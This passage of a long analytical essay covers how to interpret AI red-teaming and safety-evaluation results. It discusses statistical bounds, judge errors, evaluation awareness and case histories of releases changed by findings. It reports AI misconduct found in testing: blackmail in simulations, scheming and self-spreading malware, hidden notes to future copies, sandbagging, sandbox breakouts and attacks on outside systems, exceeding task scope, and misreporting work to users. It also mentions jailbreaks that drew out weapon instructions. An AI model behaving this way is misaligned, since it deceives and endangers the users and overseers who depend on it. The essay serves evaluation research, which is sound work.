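Kaur also claims that a clean result can outweigh a found failure, which is true only in a narrow sense. Over 520 prompts, a risky model with a rate of 1 in 100 should give about five harmful answers, and the acceptable one between two and three. One harmful answer is fewer than either model should give, so it favours the acceptable model by a factor of about 7. A result with none favours it by a factor of about 14. The clean result is stronger evidence, but both results support the same conclusion. If the question is whether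 the model can produce a recipe for a nerve agent at all, one reproduced recipe proves that it can, however many harmless answers it also gives.

### What counts as one trial

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so a clean result on these prompts is weaker evidence than one on the same number of independent prompts. If each template has *m* prompts and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, a standard approximate correction divides the total number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

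A company cannot assume that a model will answer a paraphrased question safely because it answered the original safely. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia. With an ordinary rewording of the question, the chance was 19%. That was the worst of 25 rewordings, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but someone who wants a harmful answer will also keep the wording that works best.

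Companies should also state what they are counting. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful case is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot work out the rate for responses, which are what users receive.

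Skilled red-teaming needs yet another unit, the whole attempt. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone has to start from scratch without knowing what the first revealed. Counting the prompts as a hundred independent trials would make the company's evidence look far stronger than it is.

### What a skilled campaign is worth

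One expert campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would break a risky model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.11, which divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if a risky model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts.

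Now suppose the team counts almost anything as a success, so it breaks 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones. The ratio after a failed campaign is 0.67. Even five failures in a row would cut the odds that the model is risky less than eightfold, which is weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign. So for a red team's failures to be informative, it has to succeed much more often against risky models than against acceptable ones. A high success rate alone isn't enough. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration.

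To estimate the first percentage, a red team needs a positive control, a model known to have the flaw or ability being tested for. If the testers cannot find it there, their failure to find it in a new model means little. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often testers find the flaw or ability in them. The second percentage is harder to estimate because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable without relying on the same test.

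CSET suggests testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The version without safeguards could serve as a control, showing whether the testers can draw out a dangerous ability when no safeguards block them. Checking whether they can find a weak spot in safeguards calls for a different control, one whose safeguards have a known hole. Any control can mislead if the new model behaves better when it detects a test.

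Williams and colleagues give a good example of how to report a clean result. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, they registered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above the lowest rate their audit could reliably detect, roughly 2.9 per 100,000 with about 700,000 sampled answers. The rule of three would give about 0.4 per 100,000. Their threshold was higher because they required ten occurrences before they trusted the audit to notice a new type, and they allowed for as many as ten new types. The audit found no new types of misaligned behaviour.

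The result depends on the audit catching every behaviour that appears ten times. The researchers had only one positive control for this. GPT-5.1 had sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and the audit caught that behaviour in a simulation. They call the control limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common.

### When attack success rates can be compared

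Companies often compare attack success rates, the share of attacks that succeed, to show that a new model is safer than the last one. This takes more data than showing that one model's rate is below a given limit. Testers can show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1% if none of 299 attack prompts succeeds, but they need nearly 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

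More data won't help if the two rates measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing success rates is meaningful only if the underlying quantities are comparable ("conceptual coherence") and the rates measure them accurately ("measurement validity").

One of their examples is a study that compared two jailbreaks on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers drew 392 answers to each prompt and picked the most promising one. For the second, they drew only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the first method is better, though it may be.

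Chouldechova and colleagues then tried plain prompts with no jailbreak. They sent 160 of them to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on this model, and many others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either. Still, a company could make a new model look safer by giving attackers fewer tries, so it should always publish the number of tries it allowed.

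The prompts can also be flawed. One of the 160 supposedly harmful prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps, a request that no reasonable policy would forbid a model to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a breach of OpenAI's policy.

Even with good prompts and equal numbers of tries, the judge can distort a comparison. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

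(share of harmful answers caught) × *α* + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − *α*)

Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the reported failure rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second model appears much safer, even though the models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each model and each kind of attack.

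Judging errors weaken clean results too. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after 520 clean prompts doubles to about 1.1%.

These objections apply to comparing rates. A company that only wants examples of failures to fix can still use each example, however many tries it took to find.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model may refuse two questions in a test but would answer one of them once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such differences to forecast failures that had not yet happened. They estimated how likely each test question was to get a harmful answer and focused on the most likely ones, because a few questions often account for most of the risk at large scale.

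These highest values grew in a regular way as the number of questions increased. Converting each probability *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*), and plotting the top scores against the logarithm of the number of questions gives points close to a straight line. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

Researchers used 100 to 1,000 questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous because they give developers false confidence, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that overestimates also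 cause problems, including false alarms and misdirected auditing.

The method assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates the second assumption. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky sample can change its slope. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, but nobody has checked this.

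Angell and colleagues make rare answers easier to observe. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from that version, and then correct for how much more likely it was to give them. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a single question. Ordinary testing would need 10 to 20 times as many samples. But the method requires the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have, and the researchers tried it only on small models and single exchanges.

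Another option is to search directly for the worst prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that such a search can show where and how a model fails, but not how likely anyone is to send that kind of prompt. The paper's own method estimates the probability of failure relative to a chosen pool of prompts. The estimates varied substantially between pools, so a rare-failure rate means little unless the company also describes the pool.

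OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to use a realistic pool. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write the next answer, and counts the bad answers. Its forecasts of how common these would be after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

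OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. For failures that rare, the company still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests, which may produce an example but won't show how often users will encounter the failure.

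## How test conditions differ from real use

A bound on a model's failure rate holds only for the version, safeguards and kinds of request that the company tested. Customers may get a later version, talk to it for hours, or use it in a language that none of the testers spoke. Even a sound test can therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves for them.

### A different version or different safeguards

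METR studied an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, this version was stronger at AI research and development than the one released to customers. This difference matters little when testers conclude that the model can't do something, because a weaker version probably can't do it either. It would matter more if the released model were the stronger one. Further training can also change how readily a model refuses, so a company should publish what changed between the tested and released versions.

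Testers may also work without the product's safeguards, often on purpose. In November 2026 Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files and networks a program can reach. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused off-limits resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, the rates were between 0.6% and 1.6%. These figures are good for comparing the models, but they don't estimate how often customers would see this behaviour, because the released products have protections that the test left out.

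The opposite problem arises when a company tests a model and someone else builds a product around it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared AI agents for scientific work with the language models inside them. Some agents refused fewer harmful requests than the same model alone, and attacks on them succeeded more often. This happened to agents that had become better at answering science questions and to agents that had become worse, so greater ability doesn't explain it. Each single-prompt test used only 50 requests, repeated three times, so small differences are weak evidence.

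Even minor differences in software can matter. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4's calculator trick was far off, mostly because the simulation did not match the live product. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect match, none of their forecasts for that model would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

### Single prompts, long conversations and tools

Many safety tests send one prompt and grade one answer. In Anthropic's *protecting well being of users*, four Claude models responded appropriately to between 97.2% and 99.3% of single requests involving clear risk. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6%. If each reply independently had the same 1.4% chance of going wrong, about 13% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply.

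In a real conversation, a user can build on each answer to get the next, so the replies are not independent. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests with such problems in mind. Ryan quotes its warning that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (*Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

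One of Anthropic's examples is a romance scam that the user presents as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that each question may look harmless while the whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and react to the answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. Anthropic calls such simulated users useful but imperfect in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* and asks researchers to check them against real use.

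Longer tests can also change which model looks safest. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on the same group of closed models and got a different ranking from each. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and benefits from publicity about weaknesses. Still, a customer who chose a model by its single-prompt score might have chosen differently after seeing the multi-turn results.

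A model that refuses harmful requests in text-only tests may comply when it is using tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes pilot tests in which the model operated a computer's graphical interface. The model wrote detailed instructions for making mustard gas and kept accounts for a criminal gang. Anthropic had rarely or never seen such misuse in text-only tests, and concluded that its usual training probably works less well in this setting. Its previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results, so the new release had not fixed the weakness.

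### Few testers, many users and many languages

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If each held only one conversation a week, together they would produce 17,469 conversations, the total from the 2023 DEF CON contest, about every 15 seconds.

Comparing the number of testers with the number of users is a little unfair, since most users aren't attacking anything and a skilled tester learns far more per conversation. But if one in a million of 700 million users wants to cause harm, those 700 people can keep trying for months and share what works. The other users bring problems that no tester thought to try, and hiring ten times as many testers from the same professions would do little to uncover them.

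Language is one of the clearer differences between test conditions and real use. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested how often language models refused unsafe prompts in African languages. The refusal rate was low in most of them, with Amharic and Swahili among the few exceptions. It rose when the researchers translated the prompts into English. The size of this gap depends partly on the grader. The researchers found more refusals in the African languages when they used their own refusal detector, perhaps because it could process longer texts without cutting them off.

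Translating an English test won't make it fully match real use in other regions. People in different regions use different slang and coded terms, and a good answer to someone in crisis has to point to help available where they live. Under Anthropic's guidance, tests should therefore be built around the regions and risks they are meant to cover.

### Changes after release

A test measures a model's behaviour on one date, but that behaviour keeps changing as the company updates the system and users ask for different things. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Their rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated its models' standing instructions during this period, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of those updates from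 the effect of changes in what people asked.

Forecasts from older data were also less accurate. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent traffic. Age may not be the only reason, because WildChat's users had agreed to publish their chats in return for free access. Neither collection can show what people will do with a tool that didn't exist when the conversations took place.

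### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves differently, testers will have measured behaviour that users never see.

One way to measure how much tests differ from real use is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, which labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

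A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested. These appeared in 1.2% of samples in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about the oversight process, which the researchers call metagaming, was far more common, appearing in 62% to 76% of samples in the same tests and 0.12% in real use.

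Reading a model's reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, so for its recent system cards Anthropic has also used tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of the test appears to have shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of audit transcripts reached this level for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious omission, because readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to judge how far to trust the rest of the audit.

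Apollo Research and OpenAI had tried to measure the effect a year earlier, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). After they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

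peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a larger effect in Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In one artificial task that tempted the model to cheat, it did so in 34% of runs. When the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark, it cheated in only 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and one odd task can't show how the model behaves in general.

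The problem extends beyond American companies. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Why awareness weakens a clean result more

A model might pass a test because it is safe or because it recognised the test and behaved well. The expert campaign described earlier breaks 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, so either result changes the odds that a model is risky by a factor of nine. Suppose the risky model recognises half of all campaigns and then behaves just like the acceptable one. The campaign will then break it only 50% of the time. A failed campaign will divide the odds that the model is risky by just 1.8, while a successful one will still multiply them by five.

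Test recognition can weaken the evidence from a fixed set of prompts even more. If a model recognised 98.9% of test prompts and behaved perfectly whenever it did, only about six of 520 clean results would be evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its harm rate there would be about 39% instead of 0.57%. No one has shown that a model behaves this way, and being able to recognise a test when asked is different from acting on it. But a company that claims the lower figure has to give some reason to think its model doesn't behave this way.

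Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities may be misleading because a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a model might do this because it was told to or because it wanted to improve its chances of deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

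Finding a failure in a test is stronger evidence than finding none, because it shows what the model can do, whether or not the model recognized that it was being tested. But if the model did recognize the test, the estimate of how often the failure would happen in real use can be too high or too low.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study from 3 November in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six models respect warnings, both in a test and in similar real situations from Codex logs. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models stated in their reasoning that they were in a test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Yet all six did worse in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

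The explanation may be that the models misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they realised they should respect the warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warnings the right answer. The study covered only six models, and its test cases matched the real ones only approximately. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model always looks safer when it knows it is being tested. A model may also do real damage because it thinks it is in an exercise. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside organisation's machine that it took for part of a hacking challenge.

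Developers can also use what they learned from a well-known test to train later models. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of a simulation that left it few alternatives. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that several later Claude models never attempted blackmail in the original test. Anthropic warned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced these results and that the results didn't guarantee safety in other situations.

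More realistic tests bring results closer to those in real use. When Williams and colleagues had models continue real conversations, all three of their measures of test awareness came within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in actual use. Agents are harder to test this way because they need realistic replies from files, websites and other programs. The researchers had another model imitate those replies, and at first a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the imitation for the real thing only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past replies, among other aids.

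OpenAI expects to have to keep renewing this work, because a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Anthropic also asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are in a test. If that worked, it would no longer matter much whether a model recognised a test, but testers would have to verify it without relying on tests the model recognises.

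### Harmful text and harmful ability

Red teams usually stop once a model has produced something harmful, without testing whether the text would help anyone do harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want researchers to measure harmful capability uplift, the ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what search engines and other existing tools provide.

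They propose comparing people who have ordinary tools, people who also have the model, and the model working alone. The uplift ratio is

*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

If novices complete 5% of a task with a search engine and 25% with the model, *U* is 5. The results for the model alone show whether people contributed anything or just passed on its work. If nobody can do the task without the model, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny.

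A ratio can exaggerate a small change, since going from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 also gives a *U* of 5, so researchers should publish both rates. But the comparison fixes a weakness in red-team reports, which rarely establish what a determined person could have done without the model. A shocking answer may only repeat a textbook, while a model could help someone a great deal by correcting their mistakes over several weeks without writing anything a red team would flag.

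In such experiments, researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer stand-in tasks and have to show that success on them predicts success on the real thing. Vaccaro and colleagues judge that existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, suffer from small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold one, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

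Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 produced mixed evidence. In passages that thezvi quotes from the system card, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 on a task about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel its ideas were.

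The model seems to have saved people a lot of time, by their own estimate, without giving them a workable plan. An estimate of how someone would have done without help is also weaker evidence than results from a group that worked without it. thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next biological threshold, but asked what result would have counted as crossing it.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a sensible response to inconclusive evidence, though its value depends on whether the safeguards work.

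### Harms that depend on the social setting

Some harms involve no dangerous text and no attacker. Friedler, Singh and colleagues argued in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023) that red-teaming suits harms that people can define in advance and recognise in a model's output. Other harms depend on who uses a system, for what purpose and with what power over others, so testers cannot find them by attacking only the model. Friedler and colleagues wanted companies to combine red-teaming with other forms of accountability.

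Suppose an employer uses a model to summarise job applications. Each summary may be polite and accurate, yet the model might consistently describe employment gaps in a way that discourages recruiters from hiring parents. A tester would not detect this harm from any single prompt. Whether anyone misses out on a job as a result depends on how much recruiters rely on the summaries and whether applicants can challenge a rejection.

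*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues that safety evaluations can miss harms that develop through repeated use. Most grade individual answers to prompts that researchers wrote. Those that involve people or longer conversations are often designed around a malicious user, so we learn little from them about a lonely person who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot.

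Refusing to answer doesn't necessarily prevent harm. A model that declines every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but a person who needed sympathy and directions to human help would get neither. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and having psychologists and other experts help decide what a good answer looks like.

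Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it need not be limited to attacks on a model on its own. A team can include the people a product will affect, give them the whole product and ask them to use it as they normally would. Microsoft's testers have already posed as people in distress and checked for stereotypes in images generated from ordinary requests. In the hiring example, former applicants and recruiters could work through realistic applications together and might well notice the pattern.

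This answers much of the objection, but it makes red-teaming slower and more like a user study. It works best when the harm appears within a few sessions and participants can recognise it. Dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, and an unfair hiring pattern may be visible only across thousands of decisions by different employers. Finding harms like these requires following people who already use the product, which usually means the company has released it to at least some of them.

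## Whether red-team findings have changed releases

Testing protects users only if the company acts on the failures that testers find before release. Companies act on many such findings, usually by fixing the flaw and then releasing the model. They seldom announce that they dropped a model because of a finding, and in the clearest recent case the company's own staff found the problem.

### A scale of influence

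A finding can influence a release in five ways, ordered here by how much the company gives up:

1. Disclosure: the company reports the flaw, usually in the system card, but releases the model as planned.
2. Patch: the company retrains the model or changes a safeguard.
3. Narrower access: fewer people get the model, or it does less for them.
4. Delay: the company releases the model later than it had planned.
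5. Cancellation: the company never releases that version.

How much a change burdens the company does not reliably indicate how much it benefits everyone else. A patch that closes a universal jailbreak may prevent more harm than delaying the release by a month without fixing anything.

The finding must also have caused the response. If the company would have done the same thing anyway, the finding had no influence, even though it came first. Most cases are uncertain because outsiders can often see the order of events but rarely the company's reasons.

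The table sorts the main cases by the strongest response that followed each finding.

| Case | Who found the problem | When they found it | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Company staff | Before release | None until users complained, then withdrawal |
| GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations (2026) | Outside testers | Before release | Disclosure |
| DALL-E's filters for sexual images (2022) | Outside testers | Before release | Patch |
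| Early version of Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Outside testers, with similar findings by staff | Before release | Patch, through further training |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | Outside testers | After release | Patch |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Outside researchers | Made public after release | Suspension after a government order, then a patch |
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability (2026) | Company tests, with some outside testing | Before release | Narrower access and a delay |
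| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Company staff | Before release | Cancellation |

In these few cases, outsiders' findings mostly led to patches, while the delay and the cancellation followed tests that OpenAI ran itself. This is probably partly because staff can test a model throughout its development, while outsiders often arrive after the company has chosen a launch date. A company may also prefer announcing its own caution to admitting that an outsider had to stop it.

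### Patches: DALL-E and ChatGPT agent

Testers got past DALL-E's filters with "visual synonyms" for sexual content, so OpenAI strengthened the filters before launch. But Ahmad and colleagues don't claim that the launch was in doubt.

The flaws in ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, were more serious. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in the released product. In some circumstances, these could let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and then impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

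The center's staff first thought the flaws were useless because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

That response is quick and valuable, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have held the product back for the same flaws, because customers already had it.

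### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals against the wishes of users or developers. The model deceived people so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. In some runs, the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic disclosed the advice in the system card when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

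Anthropic continued training the model and released a later version, so outsiders did not stop the release, though people sometimes cite this as a case where they did. Anthropic explained in the card that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever configured it, and that the company had since largely corrected this. It also pointed out that Apollo had told the model in many of its tests to pursue a goal at all costs, and that the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice.

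These are fair points about how dangerous the early version was, but only tests of the released version could show whether the correction also removed the scheming.

Anthropic added that its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions. If so, it would probably have made the correction without Apollo, whose main contribution was to confirm the problem and put an outsider's account of it on the public record. When a company already knows about a flaw, an outside test may add little more than this.

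### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes test results that led to narrower access. The company had judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it ran more tests and strengthened the safeguards.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

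These results put the model over a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, so its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards. Because the rule was written down, it is easier to see how the finding led to the response here than in the other cases. OpenAI announced on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. Two days later, it began releasing the model more widely without those functions.

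Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the earlier slowdown to the finding that Astra might be Critical. But OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training because it had just learned that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two causes, or measure the delay without knowing the original release date.

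OpenAI's leadership has the final say on safeguards under the framework, but the company did not name the people who set these limits or the experts who led the assessments.

The limits may also have hurt OpenAI's business less than they appear to. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Reserving the strongest functions for selected partners fits that business, though a company worried only about attackers would do the same.

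### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns among the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, but the press reports do not establish who made it.

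Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

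CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, which customers would have liked. Because OpenAI lost that improvement by shelving the model, the case is better evidence of influence than a decision to drop a model that nobody wanted.

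There were other reasons to look cautious that week. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models over a separate incident, and its chief executive had endorsed calls for the industry to slow down. A White House meeting on AI was due the next day. Even if the safety staff's test results started the argument, political pressure may have made it easier for them to win it.

The decision could be counted as a cancellation, because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, or as a delay, because customers got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November after waiting several weeks.

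In a passage of the GPT-6.2 Astra system card quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work. Poor reporting to users was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may still have been much better than the shelved one. But outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had accepted a lower standard unless OpenAI publishes both models' scores on the same tests.

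### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because researchers at Amazon had reported a way around its safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed export controls, which required Anthropic to keep the model from foreign nationals anywhere in the world. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, the less restricted version, available only to a small group of partners. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce issued the order on national security grounds and that the suspension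 lasted 19 days.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had set its safeguards to block many harmless requests so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It judged that Amazon's technique fell within this safety margin.

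Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but anyone with the report and access to the models it named can easily test the company's claim.

The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. If Anthropic's account is right, one of the less serious findings in the table led to one of the strongest responses, because a government with legal authority took an interest in it. The response was also broader than the government had ordered, because Anthropic could not check nationalities.

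Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch, but the finding that interrupted the release came from someone outside the company.

### Less time to test

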